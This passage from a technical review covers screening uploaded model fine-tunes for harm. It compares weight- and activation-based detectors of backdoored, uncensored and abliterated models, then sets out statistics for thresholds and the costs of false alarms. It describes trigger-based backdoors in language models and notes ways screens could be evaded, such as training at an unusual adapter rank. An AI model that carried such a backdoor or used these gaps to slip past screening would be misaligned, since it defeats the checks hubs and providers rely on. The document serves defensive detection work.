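| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% |

The rates for adult adapters are less clear. The paper's text gives 1.90% for FLUX.1-dev, while a figure caption gives 2% to 4% without naming a generator. Some of the adapters counted as errors may not be, because their makers could have included illegal pictures in the training data.

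If all 10,000 fine-tunes in the running example were FLUX adapters and the 4.21% false positive rate held for the benign ones, the screen would catch all 20 harmful fine-tunes and raise 420 false alarms, a precision of 4.5%. These numbers depend partly on the classifier's decision rule, which picks the most probable of the three classes. A screener could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before flagging a fine-tune, but it is unknown how much this would lower recall.

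The illegal adapters may also be separable for reasons other than their subject. They reached the researchers by a different route from the CivitAI adapters, so they may differ in training software or base model version. The paper withholds the details, for good reason, so outsiders cannot check. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the groups are separable in these data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in use.

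The study also compared Gaussian probing with a classifier built on compressed raw weights. On safe and adult SDXL adapters from CivitAI, the two performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.924 for probing and 0.920 for raw weights. But the adult adapters had a median rank of 64, against 32 for the safe ones, and twice the median learning rate. Both settings tend to make the weight change larger. A classifier given only the norm of each layer did about as well as the one given the raw weights, so the raw-weight classifier may have relied on the size of the change as a shortcut.

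The team rescaled each layer's change to a norm of 1 and tested again without retraining. The raw-weight classifier dropped to 0.832, and its false positive rate rose by 20%. Gaussian probing rose slightly, to 0.943. Much of what the raw-weight classifier had learned was that people who make adult adapters tend to use larger settings, so it would have raised false alarms on harmless high-rank adapters.

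Weights can be as good a source as activations. Africa and colleagues applied the same kind of rescaling to their age adapters, and the AUROC of the u₁ classifier stayed at 0.992. Weight features seem to fail when they depend on size. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, u₁ beat Gaussian probing at distinguishing ages (0.993 to 0.967) and genera (0.987 to 0.860), but did slightly worse on the seven-subject test (0.976 to 0.986). Combining the two methods raised the seven-subject score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so they make partly different mistakes. A hub with enough computing power could run both.

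Detection also depends on which parts of the model the screener probes. Some adapters change only the text encoder, the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that probing only the picture-making part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 missed all of these adapters. Probing both parts raised recall by 28 percentage points in their controlled test on safe and adult adapters. Africa and colleagues did not test their method on the text encoder.

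### Activation scores for language models

A language model works on text, so activation scores for it need prompts. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used pairs of requests that look alike except that one is harmful, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. A safety-trained model produces clearly different activations for the two groups. The method finds the direction that runs from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, measures how far along it each request falls, and computes

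separation = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 suggests that the safety training is missing. The score comes from the fine-tune alone. An optional second check compares the fine-tune's direction with the original model's.

The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so 10,000 models would take 28 to 111 hours on one machine. Messenger tried it on 14 models: seven ordinary chat models, two without safety training, two abliterated and three "uncensored". He tested each model using thresholds set on the other 13 and got 10 of 14 right, or 71%. A screen that misjudged benign fine-tunes at the same rate, 4 in 14, would raise about 2,850 false alarms in the running example.

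One uncensored Llama model passed the first check comfortably, with a separation of 5.45, but complied with 97% of harmful requests. Its activations still separated harmful from harmless requests, but fine-tuning had changed its responses. An abliterated Gemma model also passed, with a separation of 4.54. Messenger reports that the second check catches it, although the similarity he gives for its direction, 0.84, is above his own cut-off of 0.8.

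*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a method that needs no labelled harmful examples. It runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the base model and the fine-tune, and takes the difference between their activations at the last token. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features, then helps remove differences in formatting and tone. The score is the squared length of the remaining difference, averaged over the prompts. The screener compares this score with that of a fine-tune known to be clean.

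On a small Qwen model, this method gave an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the training examples were bad medical advice. Harmless persona changes, and even training on random tokens, gave about 0.5. The AUROC was lower, about 0.82, on SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the other three models, although the abstract gives 1.000 for all four. It was also lower for rank-4 adapters on the Qwen model, at between 0.82 and 0.86. Rank 4 is a common choice, at least for images, where Africa and colleagues found it in 17.5% of the adapters they surveyed.

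Parekh appears to compare the scores of individual prompts in a contaminated fine-tune with those in a clean one. If so, an AUROC of 1 means only that those two models are easy to tell apart. A hub needs to know how thousands of different clean fine-tunes would score, and two or three clean references aren't enough to estimate that.

### Matched benign controls

Every fine-tune changes the weights, and a large change may only reflect a long training run. To account for this, the screener can train a matched control, which is a second fine-tune from the same base model with the same recipe but harmless data. The control shows how far the recipe alone would have moved the weights.

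Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used such a control to look for a backdoor in models that operate software tools. For each table of weights they computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two collections of numbers by the share that falls below each possible value x:

D = largest gap, over all x, between the share of the fine-tune's weights below x and the share of the base model's weights below x

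A value of 0.01 means the two shares never differ by more than one percentage point. A model's drift is its largest D over all tables.

| Base model | Drift of the benign control | Drift of the backdoored fine-tune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The ratios come from unrounded values. They stayed above 1 when Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of training steps, so longer training does not explain them. The table also shows why a control is needed. The benign 8B model drifted about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no fixed threshold on drift could sort these four models correctly. Activations separated the pairs less well, with ratios of only 1.04 and 1.20 on 500 prompts without the trigger.

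This risk score is still preliminary. The comparison appears to rest on one benign control for each model size, so we don't know how much the drift varies between two benign runs of the same recipe. If a new random seed or a different set of harmless conversations can change the drift by a factor of 1.5, then a ratio of 1.46 doesn't indicate a harmful model. The study gives no threshold or false positive rate for the audit.

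Getting the right control is also harder in practice than it was in the experiment. The control was trained on the same conversations as the backdoored model, without the poisoned half. A screener who could identify the poisoned half wouldn't need a score. A hub must also rely on the uploader's description of the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how wrong that description can be before the comparison fails. A provider knows the recipe, but each control requires another training run, which is not feasible for 10,000 fine-tunes but might be for a handful of alerts.

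### Readouts that name what changed

Some model diffs produce words instead of a number. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) makes three kinds of these diffs comparable.

The Activation Difference Lens runs the base model and the fine-tune on the first few tokens of thousands of ordinary texts and averages the difference between their activations. It then passes this average through the model's output layer, which normally turns activations into a choice of next token. This ranks the whole vocabulary, with the words the fine-tune favours at the top.

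Diff Mining needs only model outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it records the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tune has raised the most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

Decoding weight differences requires no text. The method takes the strongest directions u in the differences between the weight matrices that write to the model's internal state, and turns each direction into a ranking of words. Petrowitsch and colleagues got the best results by first multiplying each direction by a matrix that estimates how later layers would transform a change made at that layer before it reached the output.

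They tested all three on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with known backdoors. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a certain string appeared in the prompt. In the simplest setting, Diff Mining and the best weight-based readout both ranked "whale" first among 72,558 words. In 11 of the 12 settings, the weight-based readout's top ten included a word connected with the backdoor. No method they tested resisted every evasion.

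A ranked list of words is very useful to an investigator with one suspicious model. If "whale" is at the top, with fragments like "for" and "who" below it, the investigator can see what to ask the model about. But the list is not a risk score, because every fine-tune has some word at the top. A model fine-tuned for a marine biology course might also have "whale" there, and nothing in the list would distinguish it from the backdoored model. Petrowitsch and colleagues could measure success because they knew which word to look for, and they describe their measure as a yardstick for comparing methods.

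A screener could have a language model read each list and score how worrying it looks. The model would have its own recall and false positive rate, which the comparison was not designed to measure. Subtle backdoors might also leave little evidence in the lists. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues decoded the strongest direction in their Llama adapters, the backdoor's reply word ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned. At 1%, the word was nearly always missing from the top 20, even though their 20-number score still separated all the test adapters.

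*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the same directions u to monitor a fine-tune while people are using it. The monitor caught 93% to 100% of prompts that contained a backdoor's trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%. These rates are shares of prompts sent to a single model, so they can't go into the formulas for a batch of fine-tunes. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless prompts will eventually flag something in every model.

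Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a matched control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with a normal answer. For the whale backdoor and the others that added something to the model's answers, the telltale words did not rank near the top of the control's readouts, which supports those detections. Two other results looked like detections until the team checked the controls.

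One case involved a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Words like "sorry" and "illegal" ranked highly in the adapter version's decoded weights, which could have been a sign that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. But they ranked just as highly in the control, which had also been trained on refusals, so the words showed only that the training data contained refusals. When the team trained all of the model's weights instead of an adapter, the words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control.

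The other came from a search for the trigger itself. The team looked at the tables that read from the model's internal state and ranked every word in the vocabulary by how strongly it matched the directions those tables had learned to respond to. For some backdoors the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked equally high in the control, which had been trained on the trigger many times without learning any special response to it.

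Both mistakes would be easy to make on a real platform. A bank that trains its assistant to turn down requests for investment advice produces a fine-tune full of refusal words, and a hobbyist's adapter responds strongly to the unusual word that makes it produce a cartoon cat. A screener who tests only against the unmodified base model will count both as detections. Any test of a risk score should include benign fine-tunes that share the surface features of harmful ones, and most of the tests above had few of them.

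The table sets the methods side by side. "Passes" are single runs of the model on one input or one denoising step.

| Method | What the screener needs | Cost per fine-tune | Test size | Reported operating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapter weights; about 500 labelled adapters per base model | Matrix arithmetic; no model run | 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters for each of 3 models | 100% recall, 0% false positives |
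| Leading direction (Africa and colleagues) | Adapter weights; harmless stand-in adapters | Matrix arithmetic; no model run | 627 unrelated benign adapters | 0% false positives at 0.7 confidence; no recall given |
| Gaussian probing (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | Adapter and base model; labelled adapters, some of them harmful | 120 to 15,360 passes | 18, 34 and 74 harmful adapters; around 1,000 safe and adult ones | 100% recall; under 1% to 4.21% of safe adapters flagged |
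| Separation of harmful requests (Messenger) | Fine-tune; original model for the second check | 10 to 40 seconds | 14 models | 71% accuracy |
| Filtered activation shift (Parekh) | Both models; a clean fine-tune; an autoencoder for each base model | Two passes for each of 10 to 30 prompts | Four base models, one of them in depth | 100% recall on the main model, with false positives assumed to be under 2.5% |
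| Drift against a matched control (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Both models' weights; the training recipe | One extra training run | Two model sizes, apparently one control each | None; drift ratios of 2.20 and 1.46 |
| Word readouts (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Both models' weights, or only their outputs for Diff Mining | From matrix arithmetic to short passes over 10,000 texts | 12 settings on one base model | None; best method had a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 |

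## Setting the threshold from known benign fine-tunes

A risk score means little until the screener knows how harmless fine-tunes score on the same scale. A weight drift of 0.04 may be routine for one base model and very unusual for another, and a classifier output of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. Screeners usually score a calibration set of fine-tunes known to be benign to see how high harmless ones can score. Harmful examples would help too, but they are scarce and in some cases illegal to hold, while anyone can collect or train harmless ones.

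Screeners commonly set the threshold by capping the false positive rate, flagging as many of the top scores as the next check can handle, or capping the expected share of false alarms among the alerts. None of these rules guarantees a particular recall, because recall depends on how high the harmful fine-tunes score, which can't be estimated from benign examples.

### Capping the false positive rate

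Suppose the calibration set has n fine-tunes and a new upload has the score s. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means few benign fine-tunes score as high as the one being screened. To cap the false positive rate at α, the screener flags every fine-tune with p ≤ α. With 400 calibration fine-tunes and a cap of 1%, it flags a new fine-tune if at most three calibration scores are at least as high as its own, since 4/401 is just under 1%. In the running example, this gives about 100 false alarms.

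The guarantee comes from ranking one new benign fine-tune's score among the 400 calibration scores. If the 401 fine-tunes are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to land at any rank, so its chance of landing in the top four is 4/401. This doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or the detector to be any good. A score unrelated to harm would still meet the 1% cap, but it would catch only about 1% of the harmful fine-tunes.

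The extra 1 in the formula counts the new fine-tune. Without it, a fine-tune that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero. Mary and Roquain (2021) warn in *Semi-supervised multiple testing* that p-values that are too small in this way can increase false discoveries.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.25% with 400 calibration fine-tunes. If the screener sets a cap of 0.1%, the screen will flag nothing, however extreme the score. A cap that low needs at least 999 calibration fine-tunes.

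The known benign fine-tunes must also be ones that the classifier was not trained on. Training lowers the scores of the benign examples it uses, so a new benign fine-tune would look too suspicious by comparison. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues held only about 80 benign adapters per base model out of training, so only those could be used to set the threshold. With 80 adapters, the smallest possible p-value is 1.2%. Even a threshold at the highest of their scores would produce about 120 false alarms on average in the running example.

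They set their threshold differently, a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest backdoored score. This method requires backdoored examples and isn't designed to meet a stated false positive rate. If the two groups' scores had overlapped, they would have used Youden's index, which implicitly weights each kind of error.

A conformal cap holds only on average over many calibration sets, and a screener has just one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for n calibration fine-tunes and a cap of α, the true false positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution if scores have no ties, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 400 calibration fine-tunes and a 1% cap, the true rate is between 0.34% and 1.9% for nine in ten calibration sets, which means between 34 and 192 false alarms in the running example. With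 5,000 calibration fine-tunes, the range narrows to between 78 and 124. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so a tenfold lower cap needs a tenfold larger calibration set to keep the same relative spread.

A screener who cannot accept that risk can raise the p-values, which reduces recall. Bates and colleagues derive adjustments that make the cap hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, say 90%, instead of on average. With 1,000 calibration points, one of these adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

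Using several scores also raises the total false positive rate. A policy that covers five kinds of harm may need five classifiers, and if each has a 1% false positive rate, together they could flag up to 5% of benign fine-tunes, about 500 in the running example. Capping each classifier at 0.2% keeps the total within 1% but requires at least 499 calibration fine-tunes. Zhong and Raghunathan prove a similar bound for their monitor, which flags a prompt when any of t measurements leaves the range seen so far. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, its false positive rate is at most about 2t/n, because each measurement can rise above its previous highest value or fall below its previous lowest.

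### How much a test with no false alarms proves

Several detectors in the previous section had no false positives in their tests. How reassuring that is depends on the number of benign fine-tunes tested. If the true false positive rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent trials is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for F gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

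upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Benign fine-tunes tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate | False alarms in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 74 |
| 627 | 0.48% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The first row matches the size of the test that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues ran for each base model. Their perfect result is compatible with 580 false alarms and a precision of about 3%, even if the screen catches all 20 harmful fine-tunes. The third row matches the test in which Africa and colleagues applied their age classifier to unrelated adapters. They repeated the test with a classifier for SDXL, and again none of 627 adapters scored above 0.7, but this doesn't tighten the bound on the first classifier because the second is a different detector.

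Drug regulators use the same arithmetic for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the 3/n rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The bounds quickly become useless for subgroups of fine-tunes. Only 12 of the 50 benign test adapters for each model were trained on the maths problems of the GSM8K dataset, and zero false alarms in 12 is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

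The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level if the tester replaces 0.05 with the chance of error they accept. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so certifying a rate of at most 0.1% takes about 4,600 benign fine-tunes instead of 3,000.

A sample of 3,000 benign fine-tunes is enough only if the detector flags none of them. A single false alarm raises the bound to about 0.16%, and lowering it to 0.1% again takes a total of about 4,750 benign fine-tunes. A detector whose true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the required rate, has only a 22% chance of flagging none of the 3,000. A tester who expects a few false alarms should therefore plan for a larger sample from the start.

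The bound and the conformal p-value are closely related. If the screener sets the threshold just above the highest of n calibration scores, the calibration set has no false alarms, and the 95% upper bound on the true false-alarm rate is again 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 400 calibration fine-tunes, the bound is 0.75%, while the average rate across possible calibration sets is 0.25%.

### Flagging the top k

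The simplest rule is to send the k highest-scoring fine-tunes to the next check, where k is the number that check can handle. This rule needs no calibration set and fixes the workload. If the next check can handle 100 of the 10,000, at most 20 of those 100 can be harmful, so precision is at most 20%. A detector that catches 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate would put about ten or eleven harmful ones on the list.

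With a quota of 100, the list has 100 entries whether the batch contains 20 harmful fine-tunes or none. If harmful uploads rose by a factor of 3.8, as new uncensored models did after the release of Heretic, a 1% cap on false positives would produce about 143 alerts. The operator would see from the longer queue that something had changed. Under the quota, the 43 lowest-ranked alerts would drop off the list without anyone noticing.

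The rule also makes the result for one fine-tune depend on the others in its batch. An uploader could push a harmful adapter off the list by posting many harmless adapters with odd weights. With a fixed threshold, those extra uploads would create more work but could not push the harmful adapter off the list.

Uploads arrive continuously, so a quota per batch depends on how a batch is defined. If the 10,000 fine-tunes arrive over seven weeks, a quota of 100 is about two a day. If an uploader posts five versions of a harmful model on one day, a daily quota of two will miss at least three of them, even if all five would rank among the top 100 for the whole period. Waiting seven weeks to screen everything together would leave harmful models undetected for too long. A practical compromise is to use the 100th-highest score from the previous batch as a fixed threshold for the next one and let the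 number flagged each day vary.

A calibration set makes top-k flagging more informative, because it allows an estimate of how many of the k are false alarms. Let m be the number of fine-tunes screened and V the number of calibration scores at least as high as the lowest flagged score. Mary and Roquain use the estimate

share of false alarms ≈ (V + 1)/(n + 1) × m/k

The first fraction estimates the false positive rate at that threshold. Multiplying it by m gives the expected number of false alarms, and dividing by k gives their share of the list. For example, if 44 of 5,000 calibration scores are at least as high as the 100th score in the batch, the estimated share is 45/5,001 × 100, or 90%. About ten of the 100 flagged models would then be harmful. But chance could easily change the count of 44 by seven, which would move the estimate by about 13 percentage points. The estimate therefore could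 not reliably distinguish this batch from one with no harmful fine-tunes.

### Capping the share of false alarms

Instead of fixing k and estimating the share of false alarms, a screener can fix the share and let k vary. Statisticians call the expected share of false alarms among the alerts the false discovery rate. The standard way to cap it, at a level q, is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the m p-values from lowest to highest.
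2. Compare the k-th p-value with qk/m, for every k.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than qk/m, and flag the first k fine-tunes.

The reasoning is the same as for the estimate above. If the threshold is a p-value of t, about mt benign fine-tunes will fall at or below it by chance. If k fine-tunes in total fall at or below it, the share of false alarms among them is about mt/k. The procedure picks the longest list for which this share is at most q. With conformal p-values, it gives the same list as Mary and Roquain's estimate.

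The procedure requires very low p-values when harmful fine-tunes are rare. With 10,000 fine-tunes and a 10% cap, a list of 20 requires p-values of at most 0.1 × 20/10,000, or 0.0002. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of fine-tunes in the calibration set, so the set must have about 5,000. A list of one requires a p-value of at most 0.00001, which takes about 100,000 calibration fine-tunes.

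| Cap on the share of false alarms | Fine-tunes flagged | p-value needed | Calibration fine-tunes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 22 | 0.0011 | 910 |
| 90% | 111 | 0.00999 | 100 |

With only 5,000 calibration fine-tunes, the procedure can flag either all of the harmful fine-tunes or none. If all 20 harmful ones outscore the entire calibration set, about two benign ones will do so by chance, and the procedure flags all 22. If only 11 harmful ones score that high, about 13 fine-tunes in total will outscore the calibration set. That is too few for p-values of 0.0002, so the procedure will usually flag none of them. Doubling the calibration set to 10,000 would usually allow it to flag the 11. With 400 calibration fine-tunes, the procedure could not flag anything unless at least 250 fine-tunes outscored the whole calibration set,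 which would almost never happen with 20 harmful ones.

Mary and Roquain show that every method based on the same scores has this limitation. When the calibration set is much smaller than the number of fine-tunes under test, no such method can both cap the false discovery rate and, in general, find nearly as many harmful fine-tunes as a screener who knew the exact distribution of benign scores. A smaller calibration set, of about m/(qk) examples, is enough if at least k harmful fine-tunes stand out clearly. Mary and Roquain applied their method to a search for faint galaxies, with about 3.3 million candidates and a comparison sample of similar size. They got the sample with little extra work by turning the dips in the telescope data upside down. A screener of fine-tunes has no similar shortcut and has to collect or train each benign example.

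A 10% cap is probably too strict for a first screen. The last row of the table corresponds to the detector with 56.2% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and about 90% of its alerts are false. That can be acceptable if the next check takes little effort. A set of 100 calibration fine-tunes is enough to set a threshold at that false positive rate, but the threshold would be very unsteady. A strict cap makes more sense just before a step that takes a lot of effort or is hard to reverse, such as removing someone's model.

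All the p-values in a batch share one calibration set, so they are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every upload looks more suspicious. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in using the procedure here. Bates and colleagues proved that the cap still holds despite it, provided that benign fine-tunes are independent of one another and of the calibration set.

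As with the false positive rate, the cap holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested a refined version of the procedure for detecting outliers on standard datasets, with a 20% cap. On credit card fraud data, false alarms averaged 19.1% of alerts, with a 90th percentile of 22.8% across training and calibration sets, and recall was 68%. On mammography data, the average was 18.7% and the 90th percentile was 28.6%, but recall was only 18%. Adjusted p-values lowered that 90th percentile to 17% but also reduced recall to 6%. On a third dataset, the procedure met its cap, but recall was zero. One in ten test cases was an outlier, which is 50 times the prevalence in the running example, so screening fine-tunes would be harder with an equally good score.

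Hidden harmful fine-tunes in the calibration set make harmful uploads harder to detect. If a hub uses 5,000 ordinary uploads as its benign examples, about ten will be harmful at a prevalence of 0.2%. These can have the highest scores in the calibration set, which raises the p-values of the harmful fine-tunes the hub is looking for. False alarms would not increase, but the procedure might never flag anything. Only the top scores matter much, so the hub doesn't have to vet all 5,000 uploads with equal care. It should examine perhaps the top 50 closely and remove any that turn out to be harmful. It must keep those that are merely strange, because removing them would lower the threshold and break the guarantee.

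### When uploads differ from the calibration set

The guarantees for the first and third rules depend on new benign fine-tunes resembling the calibration set. A difference in adapter rank is enough to break these guarantees. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained clean and backdoored adapters for a small Qwen model and scored them by how unevenly the weight change was spread over the model's tables. At rank 16, one threshold separated the two groups perfectly. The same threshold caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. If every fine-tune in the running example had rank 32, a screen that failed this way would raise 9,980 false alarms.

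The score still had an AUROC of 1.000 at each of the three ranks, so a new threshold for each rank would have fixed the problem, at least on the 12 adapters that Lelle trained at ranks 8 and 32. The score did worse when the base model changed. On a larger Qwen model, the AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random seed used in training affected the score more than the backdoor did, and no threshold can fix that. On a small Llama model, the AUROC was 0.56, although the average size of the weight change separated the six adapters perfectly. A new base model can therefore require a new score as well as a new threshold.

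Fine-tunes also differ in which layers they train. Africa and colleagues take their features from attention layers, but in their survey, 20.5% of the adapters with readable records changed only feed-forward or projection layers. These adapters would need a separate classifier, which looks feasible because features from those layers worked equally well in a small test with 120 adapters.

Differences in purpose are harder to detect. A calibration set of birds, textures and scenes can't be used to estimate how many adapters for children's picture books an age classifier would flag. The 627 adapters in the age classifier's test also had ranks of 8, 16 or 32, while more than a third of the adapters in the survey had other ranks. The upper bound of 0.48% therefore applies only to adapters like the ones the researchers trained, and the rate on a real hub could be much higher.

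Because harmful fine-tunes are so rare, a screener can check whether uploads differ from the calibration set without any labels. If the two are similar, about 10% of uploads should have p-values of 10% or less. In the running example that is about 1,000 fine-tunes, and the 20 harmful ones can add at most 20 to the count. With 5,000 calibration fine-tunes, random variation would usually change the count by no more than about 100. A count of 1,300 would mean that the uploads have changed or that the calibration set was never representative. The screener can repeat the check for each rank or base model to locate the difference. A count near 1,000 is weaker evidence that the uploads match the calibration set, because the highest scores, which determine which fine-tunes get flagged, could still differ.

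### One pooled threshold or one for each group

A pooled threshold applies the same cutoff to every fine-tune. If the calibration set has the same mix of ranks as the uploads, the overall false positive rate will be right on average, even when the score depends heavily on rank. But the false positives may all come from one rank. In the survey, 14.8% of adapters with a readable rank had rank 32. If only rank-32 adapters ever reached a threshold set for a 1% overall false positive rate, 6.8% of the benign ones would be flagged, and every harmful adapter of another rank would pass. If the share of rank-32 uploads then doubled, false alarms would double from about 100 to 200.

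Separate thresholds avoid this. The screener compares each upload only with calibration fine-tunes from its own group, so the cap holds within each group regardless of the mix of groups. An adapter's rank is usually easy to read from the configuration file or the weights. The drawback is that every group has a smaller calibration set. The table divides 5,000 calibration adapters according to the ranks in the survey. Another 5.3% of the surveyed adapters had less common ranks.

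| Rank | Share of adapters | Calibration adapters | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or below | 4.8% | 240 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 875 | 0.11% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 165 | 0.60% |
| 16 | 47.4% | 2,370 | 0.04% |
| 32 | 14.8% | 740 | 0.13% |
| 64 | 5.2% | 260 | 0.38% |
| 128 | 1.7% | 85 | 1.2% |

The pooled set would allow p-values as low as 0.02%. With separate groups, the smallest p-value at rank 128 is 1.2%, so a 1% cap flags nothing there. An uploader who discovered this could hide a harmful adapter by training it at rank 128. Groups with too little calibration data should therefore go straight to the next check, which at rank 128 means about 170 adapters in the running example. Separate groups are an even bigger problem for a cap on the share of flags that are false alarms. If the screener ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on all 10,000 fine-tunes with these p-values and a 10% cap,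 it could flag a rank-8 adapter only if it flagged at least 603 fine-tunes in total.

Splitting by base model as well makes some groups tiny. The FLUX family accounts for 68.7% of the surveyed adapters and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 4%. If rank and base model were unrelated, 5,000 calibration adapters would include about 1,600 for FLUX at rank 16, but only three for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at rank 128. Language models have the same problem. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025 and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. Even if all of these were benign and none raised a false alarm, we could conclude only that the false-alarm rates were below about 0.1% and 0.3%. Both are popular base models, and the limits would be looser for models with fewer fine-tunes.

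A screener can enlarge the small groups, because the guarantee within each group holds even when group sizes aren't proportional to uploads. Dividing the 5,000 adapters equally among the seven ranks in the table would give each rank about 714 and a smallest possible p-value of 0.14%. A hub may have to train some of these adapters itself, and they may not resemble what users upload. A provider has an easier time because it can use past customers' jobs once it has checked them.

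Fewer groups are better where the score allows it. Splitting by base model is usually unavoidable because most of these detectors need a separate classifier for each base model. Splitting by rank may be unnecessary, depending on the score. Africa and colleagues found no detectable trace of rank in their direction features, so a score built on those features can probably pool adapters of different ranks, at least within the tested range of 8 to 32. A score built on the size of the weight change needs a threshold for each rank.

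## What false alarms and missed models cost

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm can waste a little computing time or drive away a customer, depending on what the screener does with the alert. A missed model may do no damage if nobody uses it, or it may help someone commit a serious crime.

### What a false alarm costs

| What the alert triggers | Cost if the fine-tune is harmless |
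|---|---|
| A further automatic test | Computing time and a short wait |
| Human review | The reviewer's time, and sometimes distress |
| A delayed release | Days or weeks without the model |
| A block | The maker loses the model and the work behind it; a provider may lose the customer |
| An appeal | The customer's time and more staff time |

Human review has drawbacks beyond the reviewers' wages. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that judging outputs on subjects such as hate speech or non-consensual intimate imagery can be a heavy psychological burden, and that people with the right expertise may be scarce.

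A delay does more harm when people lose interest quickly. Hugging Face reports that engagement with open models peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If people want a fine-tune mainly while its base model is new, its maker could lose much of the audience to a one-week hold.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, and the model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The developer then retrained with the same seed and settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and the new model failed too. The reply was that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and that the developer might need to wait a day or two before retrying. The same reply appears in another thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*,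 where a developer asked for a release note explaining the change and got no further details.

Other developers had their training files rejected before training began. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread from October 2025, describes a dataset that OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 but rejected for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged none of the examples, even at a very sensitive setting. Another developer replied that it made no sense to invest in a dataset that OpenAI might block a month later. *Vision finetuning*, from January 2026, describes a file that had worked before but failed as "unsafe" after three hours. The message also included an image-processing error, so the cause may have been technical.

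Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from these anecdotes. Developers whose jobs pass have little reason to post, and readers can't inspect the rejected files, some of which may have broken the rules.

Appeals would not give a reliable count either. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* (2026), a developer complained that OpenAI had wrongly flagged a $500 job for harassment, although the training data taught only a small programming language. OpenAI had flagged several of his earlier jobs too, but he hadn't bothered to complain because they cost only about $5 each. Support said that OpenAI does not charge for failed jobs. Microsoft has a similar policy for fine-tunes that fail its safety evaluation, and it tells the customer which categories of harm it found. But a refund doesn't make up for the delay, and the developer had by then spent a week trying to run another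 job. He also said he had spent about $35,000 with OpenAI over the past year, so even a small chance of losing such a customer could cost a provider more than the refund.

A screen can also hold up harmless models by breaking down. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, from February 2026, several developers reported that training finished normally but the safety test then crashed three times, so the whole job failed. A developer reported the same fault in May. The customers were left without a model, but these were not wrongful rejections, because the test never produced a result.

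### What a miss costs

A missed model does more damage if the harm is severe, if the model reaches many people, or if the screener can't withdraw it later.

Some models reach far more users than others. According to Hugging Face, the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. If downloads in the running example were equally concentrated, one fine-tune out of 10,000 would get about half of them.

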